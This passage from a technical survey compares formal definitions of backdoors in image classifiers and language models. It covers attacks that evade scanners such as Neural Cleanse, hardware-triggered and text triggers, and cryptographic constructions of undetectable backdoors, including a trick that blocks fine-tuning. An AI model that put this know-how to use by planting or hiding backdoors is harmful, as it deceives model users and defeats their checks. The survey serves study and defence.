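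Abad and colleagues leave to future work the search for a single alternative trigger that works on many images. Such a trigger would be a T in the narrower sense, and finding one after a repair would be much stronger evidence.

Their warning about defences built on one recovered trigger still holds. The *Neural Cleanse* repair described earlier, for example, stopped the recovered trigger but not the attacker's own. A better test of a repair is to search the repaired model again with several families of transformation and report the smallest trigger that still works.

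### Removing a shift in the features

Some repairs avoid reconstructing the trigger's pixels and work with its effect inside the network. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) looks for one vector s that, added to the features of every available clean image, makes the model answer k. The features are those just before the final layer. For each class k, the method minimizes

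½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (s + z_i) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every image i

Here z_i is the feature vector of image i, and w_j contains the final layer's weights for class j. The constraints require class k to score at least as high as every other class on every image. (They leave out the constant that the layer adds to each score.)

This is close to a universal class distance, but it uses a shift in feature space instead of a patch. It is much easier to compute because the final layer is linear, and the problem has one exact minimum that a standard solver can find. For each rival class, only the image that is hardest to move matters, so a ten-class model needs nine constraints regardless of the number of images.

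Suppose there are two classes and two features, w_k − w_j = (1, 2), and class k trails class j by 1, 3 and 5 points on three images. The shift must add 5 points to close the gap on all three, and the shortest such shift is (1, 2), with length 2.24. Without the image that trails by 5, the shift would need to add only 3 points, and its length would be 1.34. One odd or mislabelled image can therefore change the result a lot.

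The method treats a class with an unusually short shift as the attacker's target, much as *Neural Cleanse* does for a class with an unusually small patch. It then fine-tunes the model to give the correct label with or without s added to the features. The vector s describes the same kind of change as the backdoor direction of Abad and colleagues, but this method computes it from clean images alone. In tests on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and TinyImageNet, the method suppressed backdoors better than existing defences while keeping accuracy high.

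A short shift in feature space does not guarantee that a small change to an image can produce it, so this distance can't replace a search for T. The fine-tuning also targets only a planted backdoor, as one shift towards one suspected class. Unlike MOTH, it does not try to enlarge the distances between all the other classes.

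## Attacks that do not fit one transformation, one victim class and one target

MOTH and most scanners look for one patch that moves nearly all images of one class to another. Attackers have found many ways to evade that search. Several of their attacks still fit the definition, even though the search misses them. Others lack a victim class, a target class or any change to the input, so the definition would have to change to cover them.

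### Triggers that differ from image to image

WaNet's warping and the input-aware patterns differ from picture to picture, but each attack still counts as one T because a fixed function computes all its changes. Rotations and shifts are simpler examples. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *BATT*, trained some networks to give the target label to any picture turned 16 degrees anticlockwise, and others to do so for any picture shifted six pixels to the right. Both triggers worked on more than 99.6 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs. WaNet, tested for comparison, worked on 96.8 percent of the photographs but only 67.7 percent of the signs.

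Nobody would doubt that turning a picture by 16 degrees is one transformation, yet its effect on the pixels depends heavily on the picture. Here are two images, each a row of four pixels, before and after a shift of one pixel to the right that leaves a black gap:

| Image | After the shift | Pixels changed | L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.50 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) | (0, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9) | 4 | 1.65 |

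Such triggers are therefore harder to reconcile with the limit on size than with the requirement of a single T. A person still recognises a tilted stop sign, but under the pixel norms, rotating a detailed picture can change it as much as replacing it with a different one. If we measured the change in degrees of rotation instead, it would be 16 for every image.

Xu and colleagues also photographed real traffic signs at different angles. The network labelled every photo taken at the chosen angle as a speed limit of 30 and the others correctly, so an attacker can apply this transformation physically, without editing the image file. *Neural Cleanse* recovered only meaningless patterns from the networks. The repair method NAD reduced the success rate of an ordinary patch attack to 0.2 percent but left the rotation attack's success rate at 99.99 percent.

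### A trigger that works only in the rain

The definition requires T to work on all or nearly all of class a. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, trained networks in which the trigger works on part of every class instead. In one of them, a white square changes the label of a traffic sign only if it is raining in the picture. They call such backdoors horizontal, because rain cuts across the classes, and the usual kind vertical. If E is the set of images with the extra feature and N is the set of images without it, the requirements are:

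- M(x) = y for every x in E or N
- M(T(x)) = b for every x in E
- M(T(x)) = y for every x in N

They measured how often the white square produced the target label:

| Images | Extra feature | Success with the feature | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | White digit on black paper | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| German traffic signs | Rain | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Faces of 200 celebrities | Smile, open mouth or glasses | 92.6–98.4% | 5.6–9.6% |

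If a fifth of the stop signs were in the rain, the square would work on about 21 percent of the class, far below the 90 percent that Tao and colleagues require when they measure class distance. Scanners miss the attack for the same reason. *Neural Cleanse* flagged none of the networks with the rain or glasses feature that Ma and colleagues tested, and the average anomaly indexes were between 1.55 and 1.72. After MOTH hardened the networks, the trigger still worked on 94.7 percent of the digits and 91.6 percent of the traffic signs with the feature. MOTH reduced the success rate for faces with glasses to 50.9 percent, but accuracy also fell, from 95.9 to 84.8 percent.

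The definition covers these attacks better than the scanners detect them. Ma and colleagues produced the rain with image-editing software, so adding rain and then the white square is a function from images to images. It should move about 99 percent of any class to the target, and a person would still recognise the signs. The network therefore has an ordinary universal backdoor, with a T that a search for small patches can't find. The argument is weaker for smiles, because a program could paint a smile on every face, but the network learned from real smiles and might not respond to painted ones.

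### Can any set of inputs be the victim?

We could also change the definition by replacing the victim class with a set A of inputs, and require that

M(x) = y and M(T(x)) = b for every x in A,

where y is the correct label of x and differs from b. A can then be one class, all classes except the target, or all pictures with rain in them.

The definition is too broad if we may choose A after seeing the results. Suppose we darken 10,000 test images slightly, and 30 that the model had labelled correctly become "cat". If A consists of those 30 images, darkening moves all of A to "cat", so the model counts as having a backdoor. Almost every model would have such backdoors. To prevent this, it must be possible to describe A without reference to M, and A should contain a reasonable share of ordinary inputs. "Pictures with rain in them" meets both conditions.

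In some attacks, A contains very few images. In *CLEAR*, Zhu, Ning and colleagues study sample-targeted backdoors, where the network mislabels one chosen picture, or several pictures of one object, and handles everything else normally. For example, it might label one photo of a car as a cat. The attacker adds no trigger, so T leaves the input unchanged. When A contains only one image, using one T for every x is the same as using a different change for each x, so requiring uniformity excludes nothing.

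Taken literally, the 2024 definition still counts this as a backdoor from cars to cats. T can replace every picture of a car with the mislabelled one and leave all other pictures alone. T then always succeeds, and a person who looks at the result still sees a car, so the condition on human perception holds. Any misclassified picture of a car would work equally well, so nearly every model would have such backdoors. A limit on ‖T(x) − x‖ excludes them, because T replaces the whole picture.

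Zhu and colleagues look for the damage to the decision boundary instead of a trigger. The mislabelled picture usually has many correctly labelled neighbours, so the boundary has to form a small pocket around it. They search for pockets among the network's internal features. The search starts with the feature vectors z1 to z5 of five images that the network confidently assigns to class a. It then moves these points to minimize

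average of −ln p_a(z_i) − ln p_b(z̄) + α · average of ‖z_i − z̄‖²

where z̄ is the average of the five points and α is a weight. The first term keeps the five points in class a, the second pushes their average into class b, and the third keeps them close together. If the search succeeds, there is a small region with corners in class a and a centre in class b.

This can work only if the network has a nonlinear step after the layer where the search takes place. If only a linear layer remained, the points assigned to class a would form a convex set, so the average of any of them would also be assigned to class a.

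Zhu and colleagues run this search several times for each pair of classes and report a backdoor if more than half the runs find a pocket. They caught 87 to 100 percent of the backdoored networks for CIFAR-10 and a set of car photographs, depending on the attack, and 60 to 95 percent of those for ten ImageNet classes. *Neural Cleanse*, ABS, STRIP and a fourth detector caught none. These rates cover only backdoored networks, so they don't measure how often the search would flag a clean one. Clean networks probably have pockets too, since adversarial examples lie so close to most images.

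### A trigger for every target

In an ordinary attack, the attacker picks the wrong label once, before training. Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, let the attacker pick a new one for each image. Their trigger is

T(c, x) = x + g(c, x), with ‖g(c, x)‖∞ ≤ ε

where c is the class the attacker wants and g is a neural network that computes a faint pattern from c and x. The requirement is that M(T(c, x)) = c for every class c and every input x.

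With ε = 0.05 and 10 percent of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 99.7 to 100 percent of the time on four datasets, including one with 200 classes. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most one percentage point. At the same poisoning rate, giving each class its own patch succeeded only 49 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 percent on the 200-class dataset.

For a fixed c, T(c, ·) is an ordinary universal backdoor, so we can describe the attack as a family of transformations, one for each class, and the definition applies to every member. The comparison between classes in *Neural Cleanse* fails because all the classes are easy to reach. The anomaly index stayed below 2 on all four datasets. The search may also have failed, since it looks for patches and these triggers are faint patterns over the whole image.

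Doan and colleagues then used a finished g to poison the training data of new networks, some with a different architecture, and the attack succeeded more than 99 percent of the time. They suspect that g has learned something close to a general method for producing adversarial examples. If they are right, this attack resembles the adversarial search that the definition does not exclude, except that g has no access to the new network's weights.

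Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, control even more classes, using patches. Each class has its own grid of 30 black or white squares, which covers 3.8 percent of the picture. Similar classes have similar grids, so what the network learns about one grid helps it learn others. They compared these grids with random patches on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet:

| Poisoned images | Share of the data | Average success, related grids | Average success, random patches |
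|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 80.1% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.39% | 95.5% | 2.1% |
| 8,000 | 0.62% | 95.7% | 100% |

So two poisoned images per class were enough for most targets. The related grids did not reach 100 percent because 30 squares are too few to give every class a clearly different grid. Schneider and colleagues write that their attack controls models with up to 6,000 classes, but the average success rate with 6,000 classes was 47.3 percent.

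The term "universal backdoor" can mean a backdoor that leads from any class to any other, but Tao and colleagues use it for one that leads to only one target. If each ordered pair of victim and target counts as a separate backdoor, an any-to-any attack could give a network with 1,000 classes up to 999,000 backdoors.

### A target that depends on the input

One trigger can also have several targets. In the attacks that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, study, the wrong label depends on the correct one:

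M(T(x)) = G(y)

In some attacks, a fixed table G assigns a target to each class. An early example is the *BadNets* experiment in which each triggered digit received the label of the next digit up. Each pair of classes in such an attack fits the definition, because the same transformation T is a backdoor from each class a to G(a).

Defences built for a single target still fail. Wang, Tian and colleagues put the same 3-by-3 white square on CIFAR-10 images each time and varied only the number of targets:

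| Targets | Success before repair | After *Neural Cleanse* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 89.2% | 90.3% |
| 5 | 87.6% | 86.0% |
| 10 | 86.7% | 86.4% |

With two targets, the attacker's square moves only some of the classes to each, so the usual *Neural Cleanse* search rejects it, as it does a label-specific trigger. The slower search over ordered pairs should find the square. Using several targets also makes the attack less successful, because they are harder for the network to learn. With 0.2 percent of the data poisoned, the success rate was 87.8 percent for one target and 43.8 percent for ten.

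The wrong label may also vary within a class. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) trained a network to count the faces in a photo. When a certain pixel is switched off, the network instead outputs a label that identifies which of four particular people is in the photo. It identified the person correctly 62 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for a network without the backdoor. Two photos that each show one person belong to the same class, "1", but the trigger can send them to different labels.

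No pair of classes a and b describes this, so we have to replace b with a function ν and require that M(T(x)) = ν(x). As with the set A, we must specify ν independently of M. Otherwise we could set ν(x) = M(T(x)), and every transformation would succeed.

### Triggers that are already there

An attacker doesn't always need to change the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov treat a backdoor as a second task that the network performs on certain inputs. A function Bd(x) equals 1 if x has the trigger feature and 0 otherwise, and the network must give the attacker's label whenever Bd(x) = 1. Bd resembles the property P in *BadNets*, but the trigger feature may occur in inputs that nobody has altered.

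Their example is a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They trained it to treat any review that mentions Ed Wood, often called the worst film director of all time, as positive. It classified 98 percent of such reviews as positive, compared with 53 percent for a model without the backdoor. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell only from 91.4 to 91.3 percent. A reviewer who writes that even Ed Wood could have made a better film activates the backdoor without knowing it exists.

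For reviews that already mention Ed Wood, T does nothing, and A is the set of those reviews. But a T in the ordinary sense can also insert "Ed Wood" into a review that doesn't mention him. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used such a function to produce their training examples. They write that searches like *Neural Cleanse* cannot, by construction, detect backdoors of this kind. That seems too strong to me when a program can add the feature, because a search over short phrases could find "Ed Wood" as a two-word trigger even if the attacker never inserts it.

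*INK* (2023) uses a feature that every image has, the variance of its pixel values (the square of their standard deviation). For example, the image (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) has mean 0.5 and variance 0.05. Moving each pixel 20 percent farther from the mean gives (0.14, 0.38, 0.62, 0.86), with variance 0.072. If high variance is the trigger, some photographs already have it, and a T that increases contrast can give it to the rest. This T is small if we describe images by their mean and standard deviation, as Tao and colleagues do for colour filters. After distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the backdoored one, the backdoor's success rate was still above 98 percent, compared with an average of 1.4 percent for earlier attacks.

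### Triggers in the hardware

So far, M has been a fixed function of the input. In practice, a network's output also depends slightly on the machine it runs on, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Adding from left to right gives 1.00, because each small number is lost in rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

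Different graphics processors add long lists of numbers in different orders. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, calculated a sum that should equal exactly 1 on two Nvidia processors. The A100 gave 0.99999994 and the H100 gave 0.99999905. They therefore write the network's label as F(x; h), where h is the hardware. Their backdoor consists of altered weights and an image x for which

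F(x; h1) ≠ F(x; h2)

The altered network's decision boundary passes so close to this image that rounding puts the image on different sides of it on different machines. If a company tests its software on h2 and runs it for customers on h1, the error occurs only for customers, and the developers can't reproduce it on h2.

Möller and colleagues tested pairs of devices from a set of five, with three image classifiers and 100 randomly chosen images per pair. The attack succeeded more than 94 percent of the time, except on one classifier where an A100 and a virtual portion of an A100 gave results identical to the last bit, which left no difference to exploit. The altered networks kept a median of 99.8 percent of their original performance.

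No function of the input can describe this backdoor, because the input is the same on both machines. We could treat the pair (x, h) as the input and let T replace h1 with h2, but little of the definition would apply even then. The attack requires only that the two machines disagree, so it needs no particular target class. It also affects very few inputs. Möller and colleagues kept the success rate above 50 percent for up to four images in the same network, but the attack became ineffective with more. The attack is closer to the sample-targeted backdoors that create pockets than to backdoors with a trigger that anyone can stamp on a new image.

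### From pixels to words

A text classifier's input is a sequence of words, so a norm of T(x) − x isn't a good measure of how much T changes the text. If we put "tomatoes" in front of "the film was dull", the word at every position changes, although we inserted only one word. The edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another, is a better measure. It is also a metric, as the 2024 definition requires.

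With this distance, the definition works for text classifiers much as it does for images. For the "tomatoes" trigger described earlier, the victim class is "positive", the target class is "negative", and T has size 1. The injected triggers that Tao and colleagues show for comparison are six and eight words long.

Edit distance doesn't suit every text trigger. Tao and colleagues sort most text attacks by whether they change characters, words or grammar, and count the changes. They list two kinds separately because these rewrite the whole text in a certain sentence structure or style. For instance, T might turn "the film was dull" into "when one watches the film, one finds it dull". A rewriting program can do this to any review, so there is still one T, but the rewritten reviews may have no word in common, and then a search for trigger words would find nothing. To measure the size of T, we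 would need a distance between meanings, and we would again have to find a formula that agrees with human judgment.

### Language models that write

A chatbot has no classes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10^94 possible answers of 20 tokens, so a scanner can't try every answer as a target the way *Neural Cleanse* tries every label.

If the attacker trained the model to produce a fixed text t, we can replace the victim class with a set of prompts and the target class with t. The transformation T then has to make the model respond with t to nearly all the prompts. The scanner BAIT assumes a target of this kind and tries each token as the start of the response.

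This works because a language model writes one token at a time. If t consists of the tokens t1 to tk, then

P(t | x) = P(t1 | x) · P(t2 | x, t1) · … · P(tk | x, t1, …, tk−1)

Suppose t has ten tokens. Without the trigger, the model might begin with t1 once in 10,000 answers, but then choose each further token of t with probability 0.95. The whole text has a probability of 0.00006. If the scanner supplies t1, the remaining nine tokens have a probability of 0.95^9, or 0.63. The scanner can therefore try 50,000 possible first tokens instead of 10^94 answers.

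In terms of the definition, BAIT finds a transformation that adds the first token of the answer after the prompt. This transformation is very small, and it is uniform because the same token works for nearly all prompts. But an attacker who can only write prompts can't use it, because it changes the beginning of the model's answer. Like the small patches that *Neural Cleanse* recovers, it differs from the attacker's trigger but is evidence that one was planted.

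If the target is a kind of behaviour, such as writing insecure code, there is no fixed text to find, because the code is different for every prompt. We then need a judge J that reads a prompt and an answer and returns 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the requirements have to be probabilities:

- P(J(x, M(T(x))) = 1) ≥ 1 − δ
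- P(J(x, M(x)) = 1) ≤ ε

Here x is a random prompt from the chosen set, and δ and ε are small. The second condition excludes models that write insecure code all the time. We also need to replace the condition on human perception with a rule that T must not change what the user is asking for. Otherwise T could ask for insecure code, and the model would just be following instructions.

Using the judge reduces the problem to two classes again, "shows the behaviour" and "doesn't", but searching is much harder than with an image classifier. Each trial requires the model to generate several answers and the judge to evaluate them, and a judge that returns only 0 or 1 provides no useful gradient for the search.

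The trigger can also be hard to express as a change to the input. If a model misbehaves whenever the conversation is about a certain election, a function like Bd that recognises such conversations describes the trigger better than a T that inserts words.

The table lists the clauses, the attacks that strain them and the possible repairs:

| Clause | Attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| One T for every input | Rotation, warping, input-aware patterns | None needed, but the size limit must suit the transformation |
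| All of class a | White square that works only in the rain | A set A that someone can describe without M, or a T that also adds the rain |
| All of class a | One mislabelled picture | None that keeps uniformity; look for pockets in the boundary |
| One target b | A trigger for every target | A family T(c, x), with one member for each class c |
| One target b | One trigger with several targets | A table G(y) or a function ν(x), specified without M |
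| A changed input | Ed Wood, high variance | A function Bd(x) that recognises the trigger, or a T that adds it |
| A changed input | Hardware | F(x; h), with a change of h in place of T |
| Two classes | Chatbot that produces a fixed text | A set of prompts and a text t |
| Two classes | Chatbot that changes its behaviour | A set of prompts and a judge J |

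## Definitions that require a secret key

Tao and colleagues leave secrecy out of their definition, but cryptographers treat it as the main point. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model and keeps a secret key. It can then sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells them how to change the last digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan. The bank cannot discover the backdoor by testing the model, however many tests it runs.

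### A model and a key

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. For a classifier with two labels, −1 and 1, they work as follows:

- Backdoor trains a model M and also returns a key k.
- Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ.

For every x in a set S, the pair must satisfy

M(Activate(x; k)) = −M(x).

The holder of the key can thus reverse the model's answer on any input in S by changing that input by at most γ. In a second version, the model returns a number between −1 and 1, and the attacker chooses whether to push it to −1 or to 1.

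The definition so far doesn't require anything to be secret. A two-class version of *BadNets* satisfies it if Backdoor trains the model on poisoned data, the key is the patch, Activate stamps the patch on an image, and S is the victim class. Two further properties, undetectability and non-replicability, add the secrecy requirement.

### Undetectability as a game

Suppose a referee tosses a coin. On heads, the referee trains a model with an honest algorithm, Train. On tails, the referee uses Backdoor. An observer A receives the model and has to say which algorithm produced it. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every efficient A, the difference

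|P(A says "backdoored" | Backdoor) − P(A says "backdoored" | Train)|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that A's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security parameter that plays the role of key length. "Negligible" means that the difference eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other such power.

In the black-box version of the game, A can only submit inputs and read the answers. In the white-box version, A sees every weight and the training data. White-box undetectability is strictly stronger because a white-box observer can also run every black-box test, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains.

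Undetectability makes a separate accuracy condition unnecessary. If honest training produced accurate models and Backdoor produced inaccurate ones, the observer could tell them apart by testing them on labelled examples.

### Non-replicability

If the bank collects some of the altered applications, it might learn to produce new ones. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing altered inputs doesn't help in producing more. The formal definition compares two efficient adversaries. Both have the model, but only the first can query Activate on inputs of its choice. Each must produce two inputs within γ of each other that the model labels differently, and the first may not reuse an altered input from Activate. For every adversary of the first kind, there must be one of the second kind that succeeds almost as often.

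The definition is comparative because a model may also have ordinary adversarial examples, which anyone can find. A yellow square on a stop sign is an easy trigger to replicate, since one photograph reveals it.

### Comparison with the uniform transformation

| Question | Uniform transformation | Secret key |
|---|---|---|
| What has the backdoor? | A finished model | A training procedure that also returns a key |
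| Does history matter? | No | Yes, because the comparison is with honest training |
| Does T depend on a key? | Not necessarily | Yes, T(x) = Activate(x; k) |
| Who can find T? | Left open | The key holder has it; undetectability and non-replicability limit everyone else |
| Victim class | a | None; a set S that can include both classes |
| Target class | b | The opposite label, or the attacker's choice |
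| Size of the change | Small, if stealthy | At most γ for every input in S |

Once the key is fixed, Activate is a function from inputs to inputs, so it is a T in the wide sense. Suppose S contains all inputs and M labels 95 percent of each class correctly. Then T moves 95 percent of each class to the other, and the remaining 5 percent from the wrong label to the right one. So if γ is small, M has a stealthy backdoor in both directions under the uniform-transformation definition, except on the inputs it mislabels.

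The converse fails, because nobody holds a key to the inherent backdoors in normally trained models.

A model that nobody has tampered with can meet every condition of the secret-key definition, through a loophole much like the one that lets an adversarial search count as a T. Goldwasser and colleagues allow the key to contain the model itself. Backdoor can therefore be honest training, the key can be the finished model, and Activate can run an adversarial search on each input, which reverses the label wherever it succeeds. No observer can detect the backdoor, because both training procedures are the same. The backdoor is also non-replicable, because anyone with the model can run the search without seeing any backdoored examples.

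The definition must also require that the key give its holder an advantage. Without this requirement, the definition has a loophole unless Train produces models that have no ordinary adversarial examples. Goldwasser and colleagues use that case to explain non-replicability. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) measures the advantage directly by comparing what the key holder can do with what the best efficient adversary can do without the key.

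### How T can exist when no search can find it

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple checksum. Suppose part of the input consists of six bits in three pairs, and the attacker has chosen the secret pattern (1, 0, 1). A pair's parity is 1 if exactly one of its bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. An extra circuit in the network compares the three parities with the secret. If they match, one further input bit determines the network's answer; otherwise, the original network answers.

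The input (1,1), (0,1), (1,0) has parities 0, 1 and 1. Flipping one bit in the first pair and one in the second gives (0,1), (1,1), (1,0), with parities 1, 0 and 1, which match the secret. With n groups of bits, the attacker has to change at most n + 1 bits, and a given input matches a random secret with probability 2^−n. For n = 2,048, nobody will find a match by chance. Gradient descent doesn't help, because an input that matches 2,047 of the 2,048 parities gets the same answer as one that matches half of them.

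However, anyone who inspects the network can read the secret pattern, and anyone who sees enough altered inputs can work it out. A digital signature scheme prevents both. Its private key produces signatures for messages, and its public key lets anyone check them. The backdoored network contains only the public key. It treats one part of its input as a message and another part as a signature, and if the signature is valid, it outputs the attacker's answer instead of its own. Anyone without the private key would have to forge a signature to use the backdoor.

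The resulting theorem covers any model whose input has room for a signature. Its only assumption is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Every training procedure then has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. Even with all the weights, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ. The weights may still show that the network contains a signature check, so the backdoor is not white-box undetectable.

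T exists in such a model, and someone with unlimited time could find it by trying every possible signature, about 10^77 candidates for 256-bit signatures. T computes a new signature for each message, so it is uniform only in the sense that the same fixed function applies to every input.

Someone can know that a backdoor exists without being able to trigger it. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) mentions language models with backdoors that no efficient adversary can trigger, even with full access to the weights, although the construction is not fully white-box undetectable.

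#### White-box undetectability

The white-box theorem covers far fewer models. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains only the last layer of a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes

cos(2π(g·x + c))

where g is a vector of normally distributed random numbers and c is a random offset. The attacker follows the training algorithm exactly but draws the vectors g from a slightly different distribution. For a secret vector k, the product g·k is always very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5. Adding k to an input therefore moves each cosine by some number of full turns plus half a turn, which reverses its sign. The weighted sum of the cosines also changes sign, and so does the label.

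The theorem assumes that certain lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid of points, are hard even for quantum computers. Under this assumption, no efficient observer can distinguish the attacker's vectors from ordinary ones, even with all the weights and training data. The theorem also requires that the trained layer not place inputs extremely close to the decision boundary.

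Here the transformation is T(x) = x + k, the simplest kind of static backdoor. It is easy to replicate, since subtracting an input from its altered version gives the key. The same key also moves inputs from either class across the boundary. A single vector can't do this when the boundary is flat, but this boundary repeats because cosines are periodic.

For inputs with d numbers and any fixed whole number p, the key changes at most d^(1/p) of the numbers and has an L2 length of 2d^(1/2p). With d = 10,000 and p = 2, it changes up to 100 numbers by about 2 each, for a length of 20, so the inputs must have a wider range than pixels between 0 and 1. With p = 4, the key changes at most 10 numbers, but the proof then relies on a lattice problem in about 10 dimensions, which a computer can solve easily. The theorem describes what happens as d grows and does not guarantee security for a model of any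 particular size.

A similar result covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It assumes that no efficient algorithm can detect a planted clique, a hidden group of mutually connected nodes in a random graph. This backdoor only changes the label from negative to positive, so the negative class is the victim and the positive class is the target.

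### What this means for scanning

A scanner is an observer in the game, so if an efficient scanner flags 5 percent of honestly trained models, it must also flag almost exactly 5 percent of models with a white-box undetectable backdoor. This holds whether the scanner uses trigger inversion, weight analysis or a method not yet invented.

The scanner may still find small triggers, but it will find them about as often in honestly trained models. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in the cosine model, where the backdoor is undetectable, someone without the key can efficiently do better than the key holder. By their measure, the key therefore gives its holder no advantage.

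A hidden trigger could also be much smaller than any measured class distance. Tao and colleagues want publishers to report class distances, but this wouldn't protect users from a dishonest publisher, who could hide a trigger that no efficient measurement would reveal. Goldwasser and colleagues draw the same conclusion about adversarial robustness. For any training method that guarantees robust models, an undetectable backdoor would produce a model that looks like a robust one but has an adversarial example near every input.

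Users could also try to remove backdoors without detecting them. Fine-tuning may fail, because an attacker can modify any network so that gradient descent doesn't change it. The attacker runs three copies of the network in parallel and combines their outputs by majority vote. A small change to any single weight affects at most one vote, so the output stays the same and every gradient is zero. A user who tried to fine-tune this network would notice that nothing changed, which would be suspicious.

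Smoothing works better in principle. For a model with outputs between −1 and 1, the user averages the outputs over many copies of the input with random noise of standard deviation σ. The averaged model M̃ satisfies

|M̃(x) − M̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ)·‖x − x′‖

whatever the attacker did to M. With σ = 10, a trigger of length 0.5 can change the output by at most 0.19. For a trigger of length 20, even σ = 100 allows a change of 0.77, and so much noise may make the model useless. An attacker who knows σ can choose a larger trigger.

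The white-box attacks tamper only with random numbers, so a user could also supply those numbers and demand a proof that the trainer used them. This is harder if the user relies on the trainer for expertise as well as computers.

### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

#### Signatures for attack and protection

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) applies the signature method to image classifiers by hiding a message and its signature in the least significant bits of certain pixels, where the change is invisible. The message includes the image's true label. A valid signature shifts the model's output toward the label before the true one in the list, so the target depends on the correct class.

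Ngo and colleagues also use signatures to protect models. An owner can prove ownership with signed images that only the owner's model mislabels in a prearranged way. A model can also give correct answers only to users with a valid key, or respond to a different set of signed images for each customer so the owner can trace a leak. They prove non-replicability assuming nobody can forge signatures, and they prove that the ownership mark is undetectable to observers with black-box access. The mark doesn't survive if someone trains a new model on the old one's answers.

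#### Statistical undetectability

The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues applies to observers with unlimited computing power. It covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed matrix of normally distributed random numbers that reduces n inputs to m values.
- In the remaining layers, a small change in input never causes a very large change in output, or the reverse.
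- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

Any efficient training method for such networks has a modified version that also returns a secret vector z. The difference in the observer game is at most √(m/n), up to constant and logarithmic factors, even for an observer who sees all the weights. This part requires no cryptographic assumption.

The backdoor does something quite different from moving class a to class b. It gives x and x + z nearly the same output, although they are different inputs and the network normally keeps such inputs apart. Its strength is the smallest output difference that an efficient adversary can achieve between two distinct inputs, divided by the largest difference between any x and x + z. If lattice problems are hard, the strength is at least about

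2^(n/m) / (√(nm)·β)

where β describes how much the later layers can stretch distances. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the first factor is about 10^30 and √(nm) is 1,000, so the key holder has an enormous advantage. But √(m/n) is 0.1, which is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. An observer with that advantage would guess correctly 55 percent of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient test can achieve an advantage of this order.

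A model's trainer can also use the vector z to prove that they trained it. Anyone can check that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of all zeros, but only the trainer could have produced z.

#### Sparse secrets in ordinary image classifiers

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, use a definition that combines both approaches. The backdoored model must satisfy

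P(M(x + Δ) = b) ≥ 1 − ε

for random inputs x, with one fixed trigger Δ whose entries are all small, and it must lose little accuracy. This is a universal static backdoor in the terms of Tao and colleagues. Choudhary and colleagues add an observer game with white-box access. The attack works on pretrained networks that end in fully connected layers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers.

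The game requires a clean model for comparison, but a downloaded network has one set of weights and no known distribution of honest alternatives. Choudhary and colleagues therefore compare the backdoored model with the original plus random noise in some of its weights. They prove that this noise changes none of the original's labels if its margins meet a certain condition. Telling the backdoored model from the noisy one is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection, the problem of detecting whether random vectors vary slightly more along some hidden direction with few nonzero entries. If that problem is hard, every efficient observer's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider.

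On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 93.5 to 99.6 percent of the time. Across three datasets, *Neural Cleanse*, FeatureRE and UNICORN had an average advantage of 0.12, which means they were right 56 percent of the time.

The proof leaves more room for detection than these results suggest. It does not rule out a scanner that flags every model with added noise, clean or backdoored, and few honest publishers would add such noise. The backdoored CIFAR-10 models were also up to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals. The noisy clean models should be exactly as accurate as the originals, so an observer who knew the original accuracy could detect a drop this large with an ordinary test set.

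| Backdoor | Models covered | What must be hard | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (2022) | Any, if the input has room for a signature | Inverting one-way functions | Efficient, sees only answers |
| Cosine features (2022) | One hidden layer, random and fixed | Lattice problems | Efficient, sees everything |
| ReLU features (2022) | One hidden layer, random and fixed | Planted clique | Efficient, sees everything |
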